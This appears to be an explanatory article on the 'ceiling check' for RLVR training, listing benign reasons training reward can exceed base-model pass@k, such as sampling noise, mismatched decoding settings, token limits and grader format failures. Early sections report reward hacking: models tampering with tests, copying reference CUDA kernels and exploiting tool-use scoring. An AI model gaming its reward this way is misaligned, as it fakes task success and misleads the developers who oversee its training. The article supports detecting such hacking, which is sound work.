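# Benign causes of training reward exceeding base-model pass@k

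## What the ceiling check compares, and why its limit can be exceeded honestly

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on tasks that a program can grade, such as math problems with known answers, coding problems with unit tests, and puzzles with fixed rules for checking solutions. The model writes an answer, the program scores it, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training starts from the base model, a checkpoint that has already learned from a large body of text, whether or not its developers also tuned it to follow instructions.

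A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task. For a math problem, it is a single response, including the reasoning and final answer; for a task with tools, it includes every tool call and reply. Language models draw each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so two rollouts on the same prompt can differ, and training depends on that difference. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and computes an "advantage" for each one, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is about +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each incorrect one. The update makes the two correct rollouts more likely and the other six less likely.

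Developers track such a run by its training reward, which is the average score of the current model's sampled answers. With 0/1 grading, this is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the training prompts.

Training reward can rise because of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the grader or environment without doing the intended task. This is the common definition, and *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of when reward hacking takes over a training run, uses it. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests instead of writing a working program. Hacks that are rare at the start can spread quickly once training rewards them. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of tool-use hacks on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, did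 so in 13.9%. This comparison covers one model family under one protocol, and the survey treats it as only suggestive.

The ceiling check is a quick way to look for this. It compares the training reward with the share of the same prompts that the base model solves within k tries, and flags the run if the training reward is higher.

### pass@k and its estimator

A prompt's pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, and pass@k can be much higher. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

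The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples and see whether any is correct, but the result is very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. Take ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 subsets of five, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them miss both correct answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. A tempting shortcut puts the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 and arrives at 0.67. The shortcut is biased: the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so random error in p pulls the result down on average. In a ceiling check that bias matters, because it lowers the limit and produces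 alarms that the formula above would not. A benchmark's pass@k is the mean of the per-prompt values.

### One prompt at a time, or on average

The check comes in two forms. The per-prompt check compares the current model's success rate on each prompt with the base model's pass@k on that prompt. The averaged check compares the mean of the success rates with the mean of the pass@k values. An exceedance is a training reward above base pass@k in either form, and the two forms can disagree, as in this invented set of four prompts:

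| Prompt | Base pass@k | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.70 |

The averaged check does not flag a problem, even though the trained model's single-attempt success rate on prompt D is fourteen times the base model's pass@k. On A, B and C, the trained model scores far enough below the base model's pass@k to offset that excess, whether its cause is honest or not. If the average success rate does exceed the average pass@k, the trained model must exceed the base model's pass@k on at least one prompt.

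The same kind of offsetting occurs in real evaluations. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared successes question by question instead of comparing totals. On a 50-question language benchmark, with 2,048 attempts per question, one 7-billion-parameter model solved 12 questions (24.0%) both before and after reinforcement learning. Ten questions were solved both times, two only before training and two only after.

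The ceiling check is a heuristic. Whoever runs it chooses k, the sampling settings and the margin that counts as an alarm, and those choices largely determine whether it raises one.

### Why the limit looks firm

Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reinforce what the model samples. If every rollout in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call these zero-advantage groups and note that they are concentrated on problems at the edge of what the model can do. On this view, training shifts probability toward solutions the base model already produces occasionally, and k samples from the base model should find most of those.

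A large k can make the limit seem hard to exceed. A prompt that the base model solves 2% of the time has a pass@64 of about 73% and a pass@256 above 99%. To exceed the pass@256 figure, the trained model would have to solve the prompt in a single attempt more than 99% of the time.

Reward on problems the base model seemed unable to solve is also suspicious because training can reinforce hacks disproportionately there. *Kevin*, a 2025 project that trained models to write CUDA kernels (low-level programs for graphics processors), encountered this early on with a small model, which copied the reference implementation, or wrapped it in error-handling code, instead of writing a kernel. *Kevin* explains that when a model cannot produce a correct kernel, the hacked ones may be the only rollouts with positive reward, and normalising the advantages then reinforces them disproportionately. Moving to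 a more capable base model helped but did not end the problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for a limit. It compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in three domains. For mathematics, it uses Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a mathematics-tuned Qwen model and LLaMA-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME24). For code, it uses two instruction-tuned or distilled starting models, with LiveCodeBench among the tests. For problems that include images, it uses a Qwen vision model. Both models in each comparison had the same prompts and sampling settings. The largest k was typically 128, 256 or 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

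At k = 1 the trained models led, sometimes by nearly 30 points, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On AIME24 a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained counterpart solved. Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, a score that is low when a model assigns high probability to a text, and found that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's responses. This evidence is thin because they measured it on only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently but does not give it new reasoning. The paper was a Best Paper Runner-up at NeurIPS, a leading machine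 learning conference, in 2025.

One of their measurements is very close to the ceiling check. They use the base model's pass@256 as a stand-in for the upper bound and call its difference from the trained model's pass@1 the sampling efficiency gap. The check would raise an alarm if the trained model's pass@1 exceeded the base model's pass@256, but on average it never came close. On held-out problems, the base model's pass@256 stayed more than 40 points ahead across six algorithms. The training problems are the better comparison because the check uses those. On them, the base model scored 9.9% at pass@1 and 67.2% at pass@256, and 450 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 to 42.5%, still almost 25 points below the base model's pass@256.

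### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to pass@k itself. A grader that checks only the final answer also credits a base model for correct answers it reached by faulty or incomplete reasoning, and hundreds of attempts per problem give the model many chances to produce one. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning), uses the same formula but replaces c with the number of samples in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If only one of the two correct answers in the ten-sample example above rests on sound reasoning, the estimate at k = 5 drops from 0.78 to 1 − 126/252 = 0.50.

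Wen and colleagues applied CoT-Pass@K to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was slight on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each response, under lenient and strict voting rules, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

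Yue and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They read the responses behind correct answers on the hardest solvable GSM8K problems and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, and for five of six on AIME24. These samples are small, but they make it hard to argue that the base model's successes are mostly luck. The objection also applies less to coding results, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by accident. The reply by Wen and colleagues weakens the claim that training adds no reasoning more than it weakens the observation that base models reach many correct answers when they have enough tries.

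Lucky answers raise base pass@k, which raises the ceiling check's limit and makes alarms rarer. A model that replaces lucky guesses with sound derivations may therefore improve a great deal without exceeding the limit. Training reward is inflated in the same way. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training recipe, success rates on the easier training questions bunched near 100% after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the correct responses still contained flawed reasoning. The same standard therefore has to apply to both sides. Requiring sound reasoning only on the base side, while the training reward still counts final answers, would lower the limit and produce exceedances from the mismatch alone.

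Wen and colleagues also offer a reason to expect honest gains on training prompts in particular. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. Let p be the current share of rollouts with sound reasoning and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups, the average GRPO advantage is then (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound rollouts, which is positive, and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound ones, which is negative. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the grader doesn't check the reasoning. This requires α to be larger than β. If a base model habitually reaches right answers by a spurious route, which they concede can happen, training may strengthen that habit instead.

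### Why the limit is not a theorem

No result in this literature shows that honest training reward must stay below base pass@k. The argument that this limit is plausible assumes that k is large enough, that the measurement captures what the base model can do, and that the trained model stays close to the base model's distribution. Each of these assumptions can fail without any hacking.

A language model gives every token a positive probability, so, as Wu and colleagues note, it gives a positive probability to every finite output that the sampling rules permit. If k could grow without bound, pass@k would approach 1 on every prompt that has a correct answer within those rules, so no training reward could exceed it and the check would never flag anything. At any practical k, the limit depends on how many samples are drawn. A prompt that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@256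 of about 2.5%, and a trained model that honestly solves it half the time far exceeds that.

Whether a trained model exceeds the limit can depend on the choice of k, as a graph-colouring task in the tests by Wu and colleagues shows. The base model solved 12% of the hard puzzles in one attempt, and ProRL, a model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both solved 100%. ProRL's single-attempt score is therefore 84 points above the limit at k = 1 and four points below it at k = 2,048.

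The limit also depends on the grader and the prompt. If the grader rejects correct answers because of their format, or the prompt leads the base model to ramble instead of answering, measured pass@k will be lower than the base model's actual ability to solve the task. Training can quickly fix both problems, which raises the reward.

Finally, base pass@k measures k attempts by a fixed model, so it doesn't capture improvement during training, when the model changes after every update. In the runs by Yue and colleagues, each step used 128 of the 2,000 training problems with eight rollouts apiece, so 450 steps amount to roughly 230 rollouts per problem. That is close to the 256 attempts used to set their limit, but the later rollouts come from a better model than the early ones. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of eight rollouts then has less than a 1% chance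 of containing a success. If practice on other problems raises the rate to one in 50, the chance becomes 15%, and the model can start learning from the problem itself.

### Two different findings that both go by "beyond the base model"

Research papers on this question nearly always compare the trained and base models at the same k. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes mixed results: base models often narrow or close the gap when sampling budgets are matched, but researchers report that several training methods produce gains that are hard to recover by sampling alone. A gain here means that trained pass@k is above base pass@k. The ceiling check instead fires when training reward exceeds base pass@k, so it compares one attempt by the trained model with k attempts by the base model.

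The second condition is stronger. A model's pass@k is never lower than its own pass@1, so if the trained model's pass@1 exceeds base pass@k, its pass@k does too. The converse is false, and the trained model's pass@1 is often far below base pass@k even when its pass@k is higher. For example, Cai and colleagues used a curriculum method that finds problems the model cannot solve in 256 samples, fine-tunes it on a few solutions written by a stronger teacher model, and then applies reinforcement learning. Averaged over five base models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. For one 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 60.0%, but the trained model's pass@1 was 10.0%. The curriculum raised pass@256 in fourteen of the fifteen pairs of model and benchmark and left it unchanged in the other, but the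 trained model's pass@1 did not reach the base model's pass@256 in any of them.

So even a successful attempt to push a model past its base would not have triggered the averaged check at k = 256. These were test problems, and reward is usually higher on training prompts, as the 42.5% in the study by Yue and colleagues suggests. Still, average reward above the base model's average pass@k is rare in published results when k is large and carefully measured, and it needs an explanation.

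On a single prompt, however, if the base model's measured pass@k is zero, one correct answer from the trained model exceeds the limit, and the distinction between the two conditions disappears. Such prompts appear even in studies that find a firm limit overall. Yue and colleagues list results for a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, of which the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20. Both solved 19 of these, but only the trained model solved problem 430. Wu and colleagues counted 48 questions that only a later version of ProRL solved and 175 that only its base model solved. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had left unsolved became solvable with the teacher's help. A per-prompt check that treated every such case as hacking would raise frequent false alarms.

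An exceedance is benign when the rewarded outputs do the intended task. Comparing two success rates cannot establish that, because neither rate shows how the model earned its reward. The comparison can also miss hacking altogether if the base model already samples the hack occasionally, because the hack then counts toward base pass@k and raises the limit.

Training reward can exceed base-model pass@k for several benign reasons. The base measurement may use too few samples, or different settings from the training run. The grader may reject correct answers that the base model writes in an unexpected form, and some prompts keep the base model from answering at all. During training, the model can also use skills learned on some prompts to solve others. In tasks with many tool calls, small improvements at each turn can multiply into a large one over the whole rollout.

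## Too few samples and mismatched settings

Training reward can exceed base pass@k without the model gaining any new skill, because k is finite and training can make a rare success common. If each base-model sample on a prompt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 47% when p is 1% and k is 64. If training raises the success rate on this prompt from 1% to 50%, the reward exceeds base pass@64 even though the base model could already solve the prompt.

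### Making a rare success common

The limit depends strongly on both p and k:

| Base success rate per sample | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 22.6% | 64.1% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% | 92.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 96.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When k × p is small, pass@k is close to k × p, so the trained model exceeds pass@k once training multiplies the success rate p by roughly k. At a 5% base rate and k = 64, the trained model would need to succeed more than 96% of the time. Pass@k is therefore easiest to exceed in this way on prompts the base model rarely solves.

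GRPO also gives the largest advantages to rare successes. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each correct rollout when two are correct.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured how often a base model already solves the problems that training appears to unlock. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The "before" result came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so it gives one fixed answer per problem. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem:

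| Samples per problem (k) | Average pass@k of the base model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 32 | 97% |
| 64 | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems at least once, so its pass@64 is 100% and no trained model can exceed it. On the same problems, its greedy score is zero and its pass@4 is 60%, which a trained model could exceed without cheating. This is a small set of school arithmetic problems, and harder tasks may need a far larger k.

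The formula has to be applied to each prompt separately, because success rates differ between problems and the hardest ones gain slowly as k grows. Putting the average rate of 23.5% into it gives 88% at k = 8, ten points above the measured 78%. Averaging first would therefore set the limit too high and could hide a case where training reward exceeds the correct limit.

Training also usually samples each prompt more times than the baseline evaluation did, so it is more likely to find a rare success. With eight rollouts per prompt and 20 passes through the data, training draws 160 samples per prompt, compared with 64 for a typical baseline. If the base model solves a prompt once in 200 attempts on average, the chance of at least one success is 27% in 64 samples and 55% in 160. On many such prompts, the baseline records only failures, while training finds a success and reinforces it.

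The number of samples per prompt varies widely between training runs. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained their 7-billion-parameter GURU model with 16 responses per prompt over three passes, or 48 samples. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, used 32 responses per prompt over 30 passes, or 960 samples, on a set of generated math problems called OMEGA. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 62% chance of solving it at least once in 960 samples, compared with 6% in a baseline of 64. These calculations assume the success rate p stays at its starting value, although it often rises during training.

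### How little a run of failures proves

A measured pass@64 of zero may seem to show that the base model cannot solve a prompt, but the evidence is weak. The chance of 64 failures in a row is (1 − p)^64, which drops to 5% when p is about 4.6%. At 95% confidence, then, 64 failures rule out only success rates above 4.6%. A prompt with a 4.6% success rate has a true pass@64 of 95%, so the failures leave almost the whole range open. Narrowing it takes many more samples than k:

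| Base samples, all failures | Upper bound on success rate | Upper bound on pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 95% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 53% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 17% |

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) make the same point about benchmarks in *Don't Pass@k*, noting that pass@k is especially noisy when k is close to the number of samples. They ranked eleven models on competition mathematics with up to 80 trials per question. On AIME 2024 and 2025, rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8 often did not settle within 80 trials.

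In a per-prompt check, this noise alone produces many alarms. Suppose the base model solves each of 2,000 prompts 2% of the time. The true pass@64 is 73% for every prompt, but all 64 samples will fail on about 550 of them. Any correct answer to those prompts during training then exceeds the measured pass@64.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared released reinforcement-learning models with their starting models on 300 physics problems, with eight samples from each model per problem. In 128 cases, the trained model solved a problem on which its base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. The reverse happened 153 times, which suggests that chance accounts for much of both counts.

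Yang then rechecked 121 cases, across four of the base models, in which only the trained model had solved the problem. With 56 more samples per problem, the base models solved 87 of them. In another 22, the trained model's advantage disappeared when Yang regenerated the answers, and in nine the answers differed only in form. The other three were real differences in physics. Most of the trained models had been trained largely on mathematics, so the proportions could differ on a model's own training prompts, where gains are usually larger.

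The averaged check is much less noisy because errors on separate prompts partly cancel. For a single run of k attempts per prompt, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the variance of a benchmark's pass@k as the sum of S(1 − S) over the N prompts, divided by N², where S is each prompt's true pass@k. In the worst case, with every S at 0.5, the standard deviation is about nine percentage points for 30 prompts and about one for 2,000. Sampling noise therefore explains only a small average excess on a large training set. A large excess needs another explanation, such as a difference in how the two figures were produced.

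### Temperature and top-p

Temperature and top-p control how a model samples tokens. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Top-p excludes the least likely tokens by limiting sampling to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least the chosen value.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied temperature and top-p for nine models on three mathematics benchmarks. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved pass@1 by up to 15%, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8%.

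The effect on pass@k can be larger, since pass@k depends on rare outputs. If a solution starts with a token that top-p excludes, the base model will never produce it, however large k is. Cheng and colleagues used a top-p of 1.0 to monitor training and 0.7 for their final benchmarks. Measuring the base model at 0.7 would exclude some outputs that can be sampled at 1.0. They also found that a higher temperature or top-p improved pass@k at large k.

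However, a higher temperature does not always raise pass@k. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems after reinforcement learning. Its pass@256 was 58.25% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8.

Researchers disagree about which settings make a comparison fair. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, while *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* recommends one shared decoding setup. A ceiling check should first measure the base model at the training settings, because those settings produced the reward in question. A second measurement at the base model's best settings is still useful. If training reward no longer exceeds pass@k at those settings, better sampling could have achieved the same success without training.

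### Output length

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer scores zero, however good its reasoning. If the baseline evaluation has a lower limit than the training run, the base model's pass@k will be too low. Drawing more samples won't help if every solution the base model can write is longer than the limit, because pass@k is then zero at any k.

Yang measured the effect of token limits on models that write long reasoning before they answer. Before training, the models finished only 12 to 65% of their physics solutions within limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Across physics and mathematics together, whether a model finished within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score after training.

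Yang then used half of the samples to choose problems on which the trained models both finished more often and scored higher, and the other half to score the models on those problems. On the problems chosen at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 0.68 and the base models 0.44, but the base models reached 0.80 with 64,000 tokens. On the problems chosen at 8,000 tokens, the trained models scored 0.65, and the higher limit raised the base models from 0.38 to 0.59, so a small gap remained.

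Yang therefore recommends comparing a trained model with its base at or above the limit used in training. Matching the limit removes the measurement error, but training reward may still exceed the base model's pass@k because the trained model has learned to finish within the limit. That gain is legitimate, and measuring the base model again with a higher limit shows how much of it comes from shorter responses. Limits on tool-use turns raise a similar problem.

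### Seeds, hardware and software

A random seed fixes the sequence of random choices in an evaluation. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated evaluations with 20 seeds, pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, with the largest deviations on small benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Scores vary much less on larger benchmarks. One 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.7 ± 4.8 on AIME 2024 but 84.9 ± 0.3 on the 500 problems of MATH500. Training sets usually contain thousands of prompts, so the choice of seed should hardly affect the averaged check.

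Averaging over seeds does not remove differences caused by hardware and software. The same model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8% across five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model at 26.6% but moved another from 22.2% to 17.7%. Such differences can affect a ceiling check whenever the training software generates the rollouts and a separate evaluation program produces the baseline.

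The combined effect on published scores can be large. The developers of Open-RS3, a small reasoning model, reported 46.7% on AIME 2024, but *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps* reports 30.9% under a standardised setup. Hochlehnert and colleagues independently obtained 29.7%. A reported score can also be lower than the standardised one. On a different benchmark, another model had a reported score of 79.3% and a standardised score of 85.7%.

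Errors in the base model's score matter most here, and they appear to be common. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most reported a starting-model score well below the model's official or standardised score. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a correctly evaluated base model. Recommended temperatures, better answer parsing and worked examples in the prompt could recover the reported gains without training.

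### Rewards that are not success rates

Pass@k counts successes, but the logged reward may measure something else. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that correct answers usually score 1, while wrong answers score either 0 or −1. If wrong answers score −1, a 70% success rate gives an average reward of 0.4, which is below a base pass@k of 0.5 even though the success rate is above it. Adding 1 to the average reward and dividing by 2 recovers the success rate, if the reward has no other components.

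*DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system, scores correct responses 1 and incorrect ones −1, then subtracts a penalty for long responses. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at 20,480. A correct response of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, so the success rate can't be calculated from the average reward alone.

Bonuses raise the average reward above the success rate. Suppose a model solves 60% of its prompts and receives an extra 0.1 for correct formatting on 95% of its responses. Its average reward is 0.695, which exceeds a base pass@k of 0.65 even though its success rate does not.

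Partial credit can mislead even more. In their benchmark tests, Cheng and colleagues scored logic-grid puzzles by the fraction of the output that was correct. If a training run used this kind of score as its reward, a model that filled in 60% of every grid correctly would average 0.60 with a success rate of zero.

### Averages over different prompts

Groups with uniform rewards give GRPO no learning signal, so DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which draws extra prompts, discards those whose 16 rollouts all succeed or all fail, and continues until the batch is full. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses the same kind of filter. The discarded share can be large, and *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling generated up to three to nine times as many samples per batch.

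If the software logs only the retained groups, the average reward covers a different set of prompts from the baseline. Suppose half of the prompts are ones that neither model ever solves. On the other half, base pass@64 is 0.90 and the trained model succeeds 60% of the time. Over all prompts, the reward is 0.30, below the limit of 0.45. Filtering removes the unsolved half and raises the logged reward to 0.60, which is above the limit. Measuring the baseline on only the retained prompts would give a limit of 0.90.

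Using the same prompts for both measurements does not fully fix the comparison, because the filter also selects among each prompt's groups by their results. A prompt with a 1% success rate produces no success in most groups of 16, and the filter discards those groups. Each remaining group contains at least one success, so the prompt's logged average is at least 1/16, or 6.25%. Its expected value is 6.7%, nearly seven times the true rate. The filter also removes groups with perfect scores, which lowers the logged average and can hide cases late in training where reward exceeds pass@k. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes the overall result as a bias towards problems of medium difficulty.

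Filtering problems before training causes a simpler mismatch. Cheng and colleagues ran a weak and a strong model 16 times on each problem. They removed problems that the weak model almost always solved, that the strong model never solved, or that the weak model solved more often than the strong one. These filters, along with some stricter rules for mathematics and science, reduced the collection from 209,600 problems to 91,900. A baseline measured on the larger collection would be a poor comparison for a run on the smaller one.

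### Repeating the comparison on equal terms

Developers can control for all of these mismatches by saving a checkpoint of the trained model and running it and the base model on the same fixed list of prompts, with the same software, grader, token limit and sampling settings. Using a single checkpoint also avoids comparing the baseline with an average over many versions of the model. The score should be plain correctness, 1 or 0, without bonuses or penalties. Logging this score separately during training, before any filtering, makes later checks easier.

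Both figures then need intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods for small samples of 0/1 results. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, contained the true value only about 83% of the time overall, and 69% of the time with 15 samples. Two standard alternatives, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, contained it about 95% of the time. The bootstrap fails on a prompt with no successes because every resample contains only failures, so the interval runs from zero to zero.

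Hariri and colleagues propose a cautious rule: declare a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. Suppose the trained model solves a prompt in 45 of 64 attempts. The Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 58% to 80%. If the base model failed all 64 of its attempts, its pass@64 could still be as high as 95%, so the intervals overlap and the data do not establish an exceedance. After 1,024 base failures, the upper bound on pass@64 is 17%, which is below the trained model's lower bound of 58% and establishes an exceedance at k = 64.

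Drawing 1,024 samples on every prompt takes a lot of compute and is mostly unnecessary. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems, so it concentrates sampling on them. A ceiling check can likewise collect extra samples only on flagged prompts. With 2,000 prompts, drawing 64 samples on each and 1,024 more on 100 flagged prompts takes about 230,000 samples, compared with more than two million for drawing 1,024 on every prompt.

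The follow-up estimate should use only the new samples, because the prompts were selected partly for having unlucky first samples. Suppose a prompt with a 2% success rate starts with 64 failures and then gets 192 new samples. The estimate from the new samples alone is 2% on average, but pooling all 256 lowers it to about 1.5%.

Extra samples make the estimate of the limit more precise if k stays fixed, but the limit itself goes up if the developer also raises k. If the training reward no longer exceeds the limit at the larger k, this shows that the base model could reach the answer with more tries, which supports a benign explanation but does not rule out hacking.

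### The cost of a larger k

A larger k also gives the base model more chances to guess correctly. Dragoi and colleagues showed this on a set of OMEGA probability problems whose answers had only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model's pass@k reached 1. Even a model that picked one of the 30 values at random would have a pass@64 of 89% and a pass@256 above 99.9%. A trained model could then earn 85% of the available reward by hacking and still not exceed the pass@64 limit.

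The size of the answer space limits the useful range of k. Guessing among m equally likely answers gives a pass@k of 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k. With 30 answers, this is 24% at k = 8. With 1,000 answers, it is 6% at k = 64 but 64% at k = 1,024.

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Setting τ above the guessing rate removes most lucky successes. On a harder set of the same kind of probability problems, the base model overtook the trained models on pass@k at large k, but its Cover@τ fell sharply once τ reached just 0.025. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all τ, and at large k nearly all the weight falls on values of τ close to zero. Cover@τ can show whether a high limit reflects repeatable success or luck, but it does not replace the ceiling check.

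A larger k also raises the base model's pass@k from any hack it already samples. If a hack appears in 0.6% of the base model's attempts at a prompt, it alone gives a pass@64 of 32% and a pass@1,024 of 99.8%. At k = 1,024, a trained model that used the hack on almost every attempt would not trigger the check.

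## Correct answers the grader cannot read

The base model's measured pass@k can be too low, even with the same sampling settings and token limits as the trained model, because a grader only credits answers it can extract. Within a few dozen updates, training can teach the model to put its answers where the grader can extract them.

### How an answer extractor works

Graders for math and multiple-choice problems usually work in two stages. First, an extractor searches the response for a final answer, typically using regular expressions (text patterns). Then a comparison step cleans up the extracted answer, for example by removing spaces and thousands separators, and checks it against the stored answer. Many prompts ask for the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it, and some extractors read only the last box. Others look for a line such as "Answer: B" or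 a number after `####`.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example from a science quiz. Asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained with reinforcement learning ended with B in a box. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers credits only the trained model.

Instruction-tuned models have the same problem. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 such models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. On math problems with free-form answers, Llama-3 70B broke this format more than 60% of the time and Qwen-3 32B about 20%. Unreadable answers lowered the Llama model's accuracy on these problems by 29.0 points, and failed comparisons lowered it by another 1.4. For Gemma-3 27B, failed comparisons lowered accuracy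 by 9.7 points and unreadable answers by 1.1. A simple comparison can fail on answers as close as "2.00" and "2$".

A strict grader gives credit only when the correct answer appears in the required form. A tolerant grader gives credit for a clearly stated correct answer in any form, and applies the same rules to the base and trained models. The difference between a model's two scores is the credit it loses to format.

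### Splitting the success rate in two

Let p be the chance that one attempt by the base model reaches the right answer, and f the chance that the grader can read a right answer. The attempt earns credit with probability p × f, so the measured figure is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p·f)^k

For a prompt that the base model solves 60% of the time, this gives:

| Readable share of correct answers (f) | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
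|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 39.0% | 98.1% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 9.2% | 53.8% | 95.5% |
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 7.4% | 26.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If f starts at 2% and training raises it to 100% without changing p, the reward on this prompt rises from 1.2% to 60%. The new reward is far above the measured pass@8 and slightly above pass@64, although the model is no better at solving the problem. It does not exceed pass@256, because a few of the base model's many correct answers happen to be readable. Format failure therefore matters most when k is small or f is close to zero.

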